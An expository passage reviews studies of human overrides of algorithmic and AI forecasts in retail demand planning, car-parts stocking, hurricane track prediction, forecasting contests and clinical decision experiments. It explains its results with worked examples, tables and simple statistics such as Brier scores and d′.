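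The retailer's approach still had problems. The forecasters called their figures "forecasts", so other managers could mistake them for expected sales. Nobody had worked out how much risk of running out of stock was acceptable, or checked whether the changes left the shops with too much or too little. The forecasters also adjusted for promotions and for spare stock in a single step. Fildes and Goodwin recommend estimating the most likely sales first and then allowing for the costs of having too much or too little stock.

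### The 2025 reanalysis

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analysed them all in the same way. Planners' changes typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of products, though the share varied between datasets. Upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes usually improved them, especially when they were large.

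The researchers found only weak evidence that planners effectively used relevant information that the software lacked. This is a more serious problem than an unimpressive average, because such information is the main reason for letting planners change forecasts. Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or barely informative cues. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a 2024 talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin mentioned a large error in the previous forecast as one possible trigger.

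Recent errors can be a good reason to change a forecast. If the software's forecasts have been too high for six weeks in a row, demand has probably fallen. But a single large error is often due to chance. Suppose a product sells an average of 100 units a week, with random variation. One week it sells 130, and the software keeps its forecast at 100. A planner who raises the next forecast to 120 makes it 20 units too high on average.

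### Changes to machine-learning forecasts

Older statistical methods often leave the planner to add the effect of a promotion. Machine-learning systems can take promotions, prices and the weather into account, so planners have less information to add.

Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl studied 30 million forecasts that an AI system made for a large European retailer in 2019 (*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, 2022). Each forecast was for one product in one shop on one day. Planners changed about 5% of them, and only half of the changes improved the forecast, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a news release from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked. On average, the planners' changes did not make the forecasts more accurate.

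Planners changed about 5% of the 30 million forecasts, or about 1.5 million. This low rate doesn't show that they trusted the system, because nobody can look carefully at that many forecasts. Price, freshness and discounts were important factors in which forecasts they changed. For example, they paid more attention to very expensive products.

Planners sometimes adjusted for a discount or the weather when the AI had already done so. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 cold drinks a day and a heatwave will add 40. The AI accounts for the heatwave and forecasts 140. A planner who sees the weather report and adds another 40 gets 180, which is 40 too high even though she estimated the heatwave's effect correctly. The chest X-ray radiologists double-counted evidence in a similar way.

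Hoberg says planners had a better than 70% chance of improving the forecast in certain cases where they had information unavailable to the system, such as news of a local event or a competitor's plans. But a planner has to know what the AI has already included to avoid counting an event twice. KLU therefore recommends more communication between retailers and the companies that supply their AI.

Planners made large increases, such as doubling the AI's forecast for a product, more often than large decreases, but the increases were often inaccurate. A large change is therefore not a reliable sign that the planner knows something the AI doesn't. Large increases did better in the companies Fildes and Goodwin studied, possibly because planners there could be adding the effect of a promotion that the software had left out. If the forecast already includes the discount, the same increase counts it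 twice. The datasets also differ in other ways that might explain the result.

Asking a supervisor to check planners' changes may not solve the problem. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) ran two experiments in which a supervisor chose between an AI's forecast and a planner's revision. The supervisors' choices showed signs of over-optimism even when the researchers told them how likely adjustments were to improve forecasts overall.

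### A retailer's switch to AI forecasting

Planners may also treat a forecast differently because it comes from an AI. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes two laboratory experiments and a study of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system.

In the laboratory, telling people that a forecast came from an AI instead of a traditional model did not alone significantly change how much they adjusted it. But people reacted more strongly to poor forecasts when told that an AI had made them. At the retailer, users made larger changes to the AI's forecasts than to the old model's, and also reacted more strongly when the AI performed badly. McKinley and colleagues suggest that people expect more from AI and are therefore more disappointed when it fails.

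The laboratory results are better evidence of the AI label's effect than the retailer's data, because the retailer's staff also had to get used to unfamiliar software when it changed systems. That might have led them to make larger changes to the forecasts whatever the software was called. The findings are compatible with those of Dietvorst, whose participants became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make errors, but here people were comparing two kinds of algorithm.

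The users noticed how well the systems performed. They lowered forecasts that were too high, raised those that were too low and made smaller changes as the algorithm improved. A strong reaction to a bad forecast may be justified, because a worse forecast needs a larger correction. Making a larger change because of the system's label is unjustified only if an AI and a traditional model that perform equally badly need the same correction.

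### Merchants who could keep products on the shelf

Accuracy is harder to check when the decision is whether to stock a product at all, because once a shop removes a product, there are no later sales to show whether it should have kept it. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) addressed this problem in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* by having an American car-parts retailer follow its merchants' overrides in some shops and ignore them in others.

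George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes a retailer that sells a huge range of car parts, most of which fit only one model. Demand for each part is low, and customers who need their car won't wait for an order. The company built a tool that forecast demand for each part in each shop, using local car registrations, the weather and the part's sales history. The tool recommended removing weak products, but the merchants responsible for stocking the shops overrode more than half of these recommendations and kept the products.

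The experiment lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. The researchers randomly chose which shops would ignore the overrides, so a difference in profit between the two groups should be due to the overrides.

The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it by more than 23% for growth-stage products, which were new to the market, but reduced it for mature and declining products. Most car parts are mature or declining, so the losses outweighed the gains.

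Kesavan and Kushwaha think merchants did well with new products because they could ask suppliers about them. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealership, which buys them from the original manufacturers. These suppliers learn which parts are in demand before the retailer's tool has much sales history to use. In interviews, the researchers learned that merchants and suppliers often shared this kind of information. But the experiment didn't vary what merchants knew, so it shows which overrides worked without proving why.

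Even without knowing the reason for this result, a retailer could let merchants override the tool only for growth-stage products. The company already knows each product's stage, so nobody would have to judge whether a particular merchant's hunch was sound.

### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

A later experiment had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) studied a chain of spare-parts shops where merchants could change the demand forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. The merchants' changes increased profit by an average of 4.92% compared with using the algorithm alone.

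The experiment involved 24 merchants and 17,476 products. Most of the benefit came from a small share of them. In a web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues divide the products into ten equal groups by gross margin (the number of units sold the year before, multiplied by the margin on each). The top group accounted for about two-thirds of the net gain in profit, and the top two for 97%. In two of the lower groups, the merchants' changes clearly reduced profit.

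The merchants were not very selective. They changed the forecasts for 82% of the established products with high margins and 79% of those with low margins. The chain could have kept nearly all of the benefit and saved the merchants a lot of time by asking them to look at only a fifth of the products.

New products again benefited, but they can't explain the whole result because they made up only 3% of the total. Merchants also increased profit on established products with high margins, possibly because they took more care over products that mattered more to the business.

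According to the appendix, the merchants' changes increased profit more on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, but the improvement in accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. Profit and accuracy gains can differ because a forecasting error costs the chain money only if it changes a stocking decision, and the amount depends on the part's margin.

The two experiments may have had different results because the merchants intervened at different points. In the 2020 experiment, a merchant's override replaced the tool's decision. In the later one, the merchant supplied a better estimate of demand, and the algorithm still worked out what to stock. The later method seems a sensible way to use a merchant's knowledge of a product without losing the computer's ability to compare thousands of products and shops. But neither experiment tested both methods,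 so differences in the tools or products could also explain the results.

Researchers at the University of Arkansas have tested a related approach with a partner company, using more than 3 million events. According to Walton College's *using automation as a tool in forecasting*, the planner tells the system that a special event, such as a promotion or holiday, is coming. The planner doesn't have to estimate how much it will raise sales, which leaves less room for optimism.

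### How much should people be involved?

*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) compared three levels of human involvement. A multinational consumer goods manufacturer used AI to forecast demand for 1,888 products at a large Chinese online retailer. In one of the six steps in the process, the system balanced the manufacturer's own forecast against the retailer's.

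The researchers randomly assigned each product to one of three levels of human involvement. The system worked alone on 873 products. Forecasters could intervene in the two main steps for 746 products, and they worked with the system in all six steps for 269. The last group was smaller because it created so much extra work for the 15 forecasters, who each had more than four years' experience.

The table shows the estimated average error relative to actual demand, so lower figures are better. "New" products had been on sale for less than six months.

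| Products and forecast | No human involvement | Involvement in two steps | Involvement in all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

Full involvement by forecasters more than doubled the error for new products but halved it for established products when forecasting 13 weeks ahead. For established products two weeks ahead, moderate involvement worked best. Revilla and colleagues argue that forecasters can recognise an unusual change when they have a long sales history to compare it with, but see patterns in random variation when they have little history.

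In the car-parts experiments, by contrast, people did best with new products. A car-parts merchant could ask suppliers about early demand, while the consumer-goods forecasters may have had no equally good source for a product launched a few months earlier. The computer's forecast gets worse when data is scarce, but a person can improve on it only if she has information from somewhere else. The merchants in the 2020 experiment also only had to decide whether to keep a product, which they could get right even with a poor estimate of its sales.

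When the AI worked alone, its 13-week forecasts were worse for established products than for new ones, although the researchers expected established products to be easier to predict. The forecasters may have looked good on established products partly because the AI did so badly. The researchers also used only the results from the last week of a 50-week period that ended in April 2020, soon after Covid-19 disrupted life in China, so the best level of human involvement might be different in an ordinary year.

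### Pressure from shop owners

Managers may know when their judgement is useful and still override a model far too often. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, an article in FM magazine, describes a study by the accounting researchers Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole of a car-parts retailer with thousands of shops. A model recommended which parts each shop should stock, and a handful of managers could override it.

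In the product category studied, managers overrode 48% of the model's recommendations. They made the right decision in 53% of cases. In 38% they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they accepted a recommendation they could have improved.

So only about one override in five was justified, or about 10% of all decisions. If the model was right whenever an override was unjustified, following it every time would have produced the right decision in about 80% of cases. Under the break-even rule, managers would then have needed to be about four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, but they overrode about half of each. The 80% may be too high, because some unjustified overrides may have changed recommendations that did need changing, but in the wrong direction. Even so, managers would have needed to do much better to justify overriding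 nearly half of the model's recommendations.

The researchers report that managers' judgement improved decisions when the model had little data or demand was volatile. Managers were only slightly more likely to override the model in these situations. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, so a manager who overrode 48% of recommendations for the older parts would override about 50% for the new ones.

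Some of the retailer's shops belonged to independent owners, who worried more about cash and tended to see the model as a way to sell them more stock. Managers overrode the model no more often for these shops than for company-owned ones, but 37% of their overrides for independent shops were downward, compared with 7% for company-owned shops. These downward changes made decisions worse, because the shops often went without parts that would probably have sold.

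In the companies Fildes and Goodwin studied, optimism and office politics pushed forecasts up, and downward changes were more accurate than upward ones. Here the pressure came from owners who wanted less stock, and downward changes did the harm. A company looking for its least reliable changes should therefore look at those that suit the people putting pressure on its planners, whether the changes go up or down. The owners may still have been acting sensibly, since someone short of cash might prefer missing a sale to paying for a part that could sit on the shelf for months.

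### Why good information may not be enough

Even a planner with useful information can make forecasts worse, and Kesavan and colleagues show why with a short piece of algebra. Let ε be the computer's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let η be the planner's change. The new error is ε + η. Its variance, which measures how widely the errors are scattered, is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

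The covariance, cov(ε, η), is negative if the planner tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Her changes also have a variance of their own, which adds to the total. They make the errors less scattered only if

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η).

In the 2025 spare-parts experiment, the merchants' changes reduced the variance of the forecast errors by about 1,770. The changes had a variance of 2,361, which increased the error variance by that amount, but their covariance with the computer's errors was −2,065, which decreased the error variance by twice 2,065, or 4,130.

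The merchants met the condition comfortably, but a planner can fail it even if she always changes forecasts in the right direction. Suppose the computer's forecast is always either 10 units too high or 10 units too low. A planner who can tell which, but changes the forecast by 40 units, turns every error of 10 into an error of 30. She would do better to make smaller changes in the same direction.

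Consistent optimism is easier to correct than random adjustments. If a planner's forecasts are always 10% too high, the company can allow for it. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that removing bias from planners' adjusted forecasts improved them. But if a planner raises some forecasts and lowers others for no good reason, there is no regular error to remove.

A company could discourage these small changes by requiring planners to give a reason for each change and rejecting any below a minimum size. This is nearly the opposite of the remedy in Dietvorst's experiments, where people were more willing to use a model if they could make small changes to it. With a minimum size, planners could still make a large change when they know about an event the software has missed, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. But they might also make larger changes than they think are right in order to reach the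 minimum, and none of the studies described here tested such a rule.

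## How weather and world-event forecasters use AI

Weather forecasters learn whether their changes to a computer's forecast helped even sooner than demand planners do. A hurricane forecaster who moves a storm's predicted path east of where the computer put it can compare both predictions with the storm's actual position 12 hours later. People who forecast elections or exchange rates may wait months to learn whether a single forecast was right. If quick feedback teaches professionals when to override a computer, weather forecasters should be better at it than most.

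### From model guidance to an official forecast

Forecasters call the output of weather models "guidance". Conventional models start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve physical equations to predict how it will change. Forecasters compare several models, look at the latest observations and write their own forecast, which may match one model or fall between them.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes how forecasters work at the US National Hurricane Center. Every six hours, they predict each storm's track (the path of its centre) and intensity (its highest sustained wind speed) for up to five days ahead. They have three hours to make each forecast, and the main American model's latest run arrives about an hour too late. For a forecast based on noon conditions, they use the model's 6 a.m. run, which software shifts to match the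 storm's actual position at noon. They also have "consensus" guidance, which averages several models or weights them by past performance. After the season, the Hurricane Center scores every forecast against its best reconstruction of what each storm did.

Forecasters' changes improved on an earlier generation of models. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), Novak, Bailey and colleagues checked several years of rainfall and maximum temperature forecasts from another US government centre. The human forecasts were more accurate than the raw output of individual models, and over two decades the forecasters achieved improvements of 20% to 40%.

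However, raw model output is easy to beat. If a model is always two degrees too cold in a certain valley, a forecaster can improve its forecast by adding two degrees, but so can a simple statistical correction. Weather services have long used such corrections, known as model output statistics. *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, by Baars, Mass and Albright, cites 1997 research in which an average of corrected forecasts did particularly well against human forecasters in contests. A large human gain may partly reflect a weak computer forecast, as with the sales planners whose software had too little history.

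### Official forecasts and Google DeepMind's hurricane model

In 2025, the hurricane center used AI weather models in its live forecasting for the first time. These models learn how the atmosphere tends to develop from decades of past weather, and they run much faster than models that solve equations. Google DeepMind developed one of them with the center. It produces many possible tracks for each storm, and Cangialosi and colleagues compared the average track with the official forecast.

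The table shows the average error in the predicted position, in nautical miles.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's average error three days ahead was 18% smaller than the forecasters', although Cangialosi and colleagues describe its advantage there as slight. In the eastern Pacific, its error four days ahead was 27% smaller, even though the forecasters had one of their most accurate seasons ever for tracks.

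The forecasters did better on intensity. In the Atlantic, they and DeepMind were about equally accurate beyond the first 12 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters were more accurate at every range, with an average error of 10.5 knots three days ahead, compared with DeepMind's 12.9.

Forecasters also did well on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The center scores these forecasts with the critical success index, which leaves out the many occasions when nobody expected rapid intensification and none occurred. If forecasters predict ten episodes, six of them happen, and two others happen that they didn't predict, the index is 6 divided by 12, or 0.5. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts correctly predicted more of these episodes than the models did and had a higher index. The center only began using AI models in 2025, so this is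 mainly evidence that forecasters improved on conventional models.

One season is a small sample. The Atlantic comparison includes 103 forecasts for three days ahead, but they come from only about eleven storms, and if a model's forecast for a storm is wrong, its next one, six hours later, is often wrong too. Picking the best of a dozen models after the season also overstates the winner's accuracy. But in the 2026 season up to September 6, DeepMind's average track error was again lower than that of the official forecast and every other publicly available model. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives these figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane center.

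The forecasters look better against consensus models. In the Atlantic in 2025, their track errors were smaller than those of the three main consensus models at every range up to four days, and 7% smaller than the best of them at three days. Over 2023 to 2025, the forecasters and the consensus models were about equally skilful. The forecasters may have done better in 2025 because they could now see DeepMind's tracks. If so, following some of the AI's advice made their forecasts more accurate, and following it more closely would have improved them further.

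### How forecasters decide when to depart from the AI

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the National Hurricane Center and its partners tested AI models before using them for operational decisions. Forecasters began to include the models in their guidance during the 2025 season as they gained experience. Hogsett values the models partly because they make different kinds of errors from conventional ones, which helps forecasters see how uncertain a prediction is.

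This explains how the center came to trust AI models in general, but not how a forecaster decides whether to follow one on a particular storm. Hogsett also says the official forecast is better than any individual model, but the 2025 track results contradict this.

Forecasters handled conflicting guidance well during Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. According to slides from NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, the models disagreed widely because the winds steering the storm were weak and it was unclear how fast the storm would develop. Four days before landfall, the center predicted that a major hurricane would cross western Jamaica, and its track was off by only 11 nautical miles. The official forecasts were more accurate than those of nearly every model, though DeepMind's were about as accurate or slightly better. Hogsett says the AI models identified the likely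 track and intensity very early, so part of the forecasters' skill may have been recognising which guidance to follow.

The forecasters had good reasons not to copy DeepMind's model from the start. It was new to live forecasting and unavailable for the season's first storms. Official forecasts also change less from one cycle to the next than the main conventional models do, which helps people planning an evacuation. A forecaster who moves only halfway towards a model's new track, in case the next run moves back, may give up some accuracy to keep the forecast steady. Like the retailer's staff who added spare stock to their sales forecasts, she has aims besides minimising the average error.

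The same AI model can also be good at one part of a forecast and bad at another. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that an AI model from the European Centre, which runs a leading conventional weather model, had lower track errors than the official forecast in 2025 but showed no skill at predicting intensity. A forecaster who knows this can use the model's track forecasts and disregard its intensity forecasts, without deciding again for each storm which to trust.

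### Probabilities and the Brier score

Forecasters of political and economic events usually give probabilities. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, she has not necessarily made a mistake, so researchers score many forecasts together. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Logg and colleagues added the squares for both possible outcomes, which doubles the score.)

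Suppose an AI gives an event an 80% chance and a forecaster lowers this to 60%.

| Outcome | AI's score | Forecaster's score | Effect of her change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.04 | 0.16 | Worse by 0.12 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.64 | 0.36 | Better by 0.28 |

If the event's true probability is q, a forecast of f has an average score of

(f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the change helps on average only if the true probability is closer to 60% than to 80%, that is, below 70%.

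A change that improves a forecaster's average score will often worsen the score on a single question. If the true probability is 65%, lowering the forecast to 60% improves the average score by 0.02 but worsens the score 65% of the time. The forecaster would need about 360 independent questions like this one before the expected gain was twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real effect from luck.

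### A poor assistant that still helped

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could help members of the public make forecasts. In November 2023, 991 online participants predicted six quantities for the end of the year, including the value of an American share index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the number of commercial flights in operation.

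Participants in all three groups had a chatbot. One group used GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. A second group used the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used an older, weaker model instructed not to make forecasts.

Because the answers were numbers, the researchers measured how far each forecast was from the truth and put the six questions on a common scale.

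| Assistant | Average error, six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Superforecasting instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Instructions to reason badly | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The superforecasting assistant reduced the error by 24% and the badly instructed one by 28%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the badly instructed assistant's own forecasts were less accurate on all six questions. When the researchers asked it directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the superforecasting assistant.

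The two assistants looked equally helpful because of one unusual question about the Bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power. Some participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. Those with the badly instructed assistant gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced the error by 41% and the other by 29%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested again on new data.

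The badly instructed assistant still helped when the Bitcoin question was excluded. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think more carefully. An inaccurate estimate of roughly the right size may also help people who don't know whether the answer is in the thousands or the millions. The assistant's direct estimate of the number of flights was 46% too high, but its users had an average error of 0.03 on that question, compared with 0.39 in the control group. Its estimate of the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble was 70% too high, and its users did slightly worse than the control group on that question.

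Poor advice may also harm a group's combined forecast more than its members' individual forecasts. When the Bitcoin question is excluded, people with the badly instructed assistant had smaller individual errors than the control group, but their median forecasts had an average error of 0.28, compared with 0.15 in the control group. When people guess independently, some guess too high and others too low, so the median is often better than most of the guesses. If they all consult the same biased chatbot, their errors tend to be in the same direction and no longer cancel out.

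The control group also had a chatbot, so the experiment did not compare people using AI with people working alone. It also can't show how well people override AI, since participants gave no forecast before using the assistant. More skilled participants benefited about as much as the others, but the researchers judged skill from just three short questions, and the participants were not professional forecasters.

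### AI against expert forecasters

Since 2025, AI systems have gone from well behind experts to roughly level with them in forecasting contests. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, with a team of the best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports the scores in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, where a negative score means the bots did worse.

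| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer 2026 gap was far too small to show that either team was better. Individually, four of the ten Pros still finished ahead of every bot.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has produced similar results. Software generates some of its questions from data series, such as economic statistics. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's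 system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human results are not updated. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is sound. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence of near parity because the Pros and the bots forecast the same questions in the same season.

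Earlier claims that AI had caught up were weaker. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses up to May, points out that most relied on questions whose answers were already known. A system that searches the web for background on such a question may find an article written after the event.

On September 5, 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times). The cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and it covers only about four months. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares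 such tournaments to exhibition matches.

Experts may keep an advantage on other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, discusses conditional forecasts, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a particular party won an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts consulted for the article thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

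### Experts who see a forecast before making their own

These contests compare AI and human forecasts, but they don't test whether an expert who sees the AI's forecast can improve it. An expert who is less accurate than the AI overall may still know when to reject its forecast, and one who is just as accurate as the AI may make its forecast worse with careless changes.

Human competitors in the contests also use AI. De Neufville says top forecasters already use it to find information and add to their own analysis. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's system like another professional helping him improve his predictions. Neither account compares the AI's original forecasts with the person's final ones.

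ForecastBench's market questions come closer to testing overrides, because each comes with the current market price, which works as a probability forecast that forecasters can copy or change. In *The copier line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) checked the results of 527 entrants up to August 11. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the price. None reliably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 entrants would pass a test at the 5% level by luck alone. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price.

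This suggests that even superforecasters find it hard to improve on a good forecast they have already seen. But a market price combines the views of many traders, who may have used AI themselves, and it comes without an explanation. The superforecasters' median also hides individual changes, because one person's good override can cancel another's bad one. To compare experts with the AI alone, as the break-even rule does, researchers would need to record an AI's probability, each expert's changes to it and the outcome.

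### Does quick feedback lead to better overrides?

The hurricane forecasters' record against consensus guidance suggests that feedback can help, but feedback alone can't explain it, because demand planners also see results within weeks and their changes often make forecasts worse. The hurricane center scores its forecasts against every major model and publishes the results, while the companies Fildes and Goodwin studied kept no effective record of planners' reasons. Hurricane forecasters also get fresh observations, such as measurements from aircraft flying into a storm, though the models use these too.

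Quick feedback has not removed all of the forecasters' biases. The center gives each area of disturbed weather a probability of becoming a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven. In the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, the two-day probabilities were fairly close to how often cyclones formed, but most of the seven-day probabilities were too low. The seven-day outlook began only in 2023, but the forecasters learn each result within a week and made 664 forecasts of cyclone formation in the Atlantic in 2025 alone, so they have had many chances to notice that they should raise these probabilities.

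The forecasters also had a full season of results showing that DeepMind's tracks were more accurate than their own, yet official forecasts were still less accurate than the model's in 2026. They may be adapting slowly, or they may be accepting a larger average error to keep their forecasts steadier.

Forecasters of world events would learn even more slowly from outcomes alone. A forecaster who answered 50 suitable questions a year would need about seven years to collect the 360 in the earlier example, and the AI she was correcting would be long out of date by then.

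No comparison here changes the speed of feedback while keeping the forecasters, the task and the quality of the guidance the same. The hurricane center could at least measure its overrides directly by asking forecasters to save one predicted track before they open DeepMind's forecast and another afterwards. Within five days, it could compare both tracks with DeepMind's and with the storm's actual path.

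## Whether professionals can tell when the AI is wrong

Hurricane forecasters learn within days whether they were right to depart from a model, yet they still repeat some errors. In an experiment, researchers can give feedback immediately and decide in advance which advice will be wrong, which lets them test whether professionals treat wrong advice differently from right advice.

### What a direct test has to measure

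A direct test of whether professionals can tell when the AI is wrong compares how often the same people override wrong advice with how often they override right advice. Doctors who reject 60% of wrong advice may be good at spotting errors, or they may reject right advice just as often.

Psychologists separate these possibilities with a measure called d′ ("d prime"). They convert each rate to a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it, and subtract one from the other:

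d′ = z(h) − z(f).

Someone who overrides right and wrong advice at the same rate has a d′ of 0, however suspicious she is. In the earlier example, the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the professional overrides 40 of its errors and 80 of its correct answers.

| | Overrides of wrong advice | Overrides of right advice | d′ | Correct decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 9% | 1.1 | 860 |
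| After becoming more suspicious | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 780 |
| After getting better at spotting errors | 60% | 9% | 1.6 | 880 |

A study that included only cases where the AI was wrong would report the same improvement in the last two rows. But in the second row she has only lowered her trust in the AI, which is accurate enough that she loses 80 correct decisions as a result.

A doctor who never looks at the AI's advice but is usually right will give answers that differ from the AI's more often when it is wrong. A positive d′ therefore doesn't prove that a doctor noticed anything odd about the advice. To test that, researchers also need her answer before she sees the advice, or a comparison group that never sees it.

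Researchers should also record a doctor's confidence, because a doctor who accepts wrong advice with doubts may order another test or ask a colleague. Confidence can also change without the doctor looking at the evidence again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the rating, they sometimes said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was greater trust in the AI.

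Professionals don't always override AI recommendations they doubt. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice, but relied mainly on their own judgment. The dermatologists could tell correct advice from incorrect to some extent, though people who rarely follow an AI will also miss much of its good advice.

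### Doctors who saw the evidence against the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would notice from their own patients' results that an AI was wrong. They recruited 223 physicians online, each of whom took part in one of two experiments. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients "highly sensitive" to a new drug and half "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

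The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

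| Experiment and label | Share of patients given the drug | Average effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, "lowly sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, "lowly sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and thought the drug worked better for them. In the second experiment, they also failed to notice that the drug didn't work.

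In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions made the labels look accurate. The physicians gave an effective drug to fewer of the "lowly sensitive" patients, so only about 48% of that group would have recovered, compared with 65% of the others. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. A hospital could make the same mistake if it used an AI's prediction to decide who received treatment and then judged the prediction by who got better.

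Each physician also had limited evidence. In the first experiment, each treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With samples that small, chance alone would often produce a gap of 14 percentage points between the two groups' recovery rates. Chance would produce gaps in either direction equally often, so it can't explain why physicians on average rated the drug 18.5 points higher for one group. But a physician who began with good reason to trust the AI didn't see overwhelming evidence against it.

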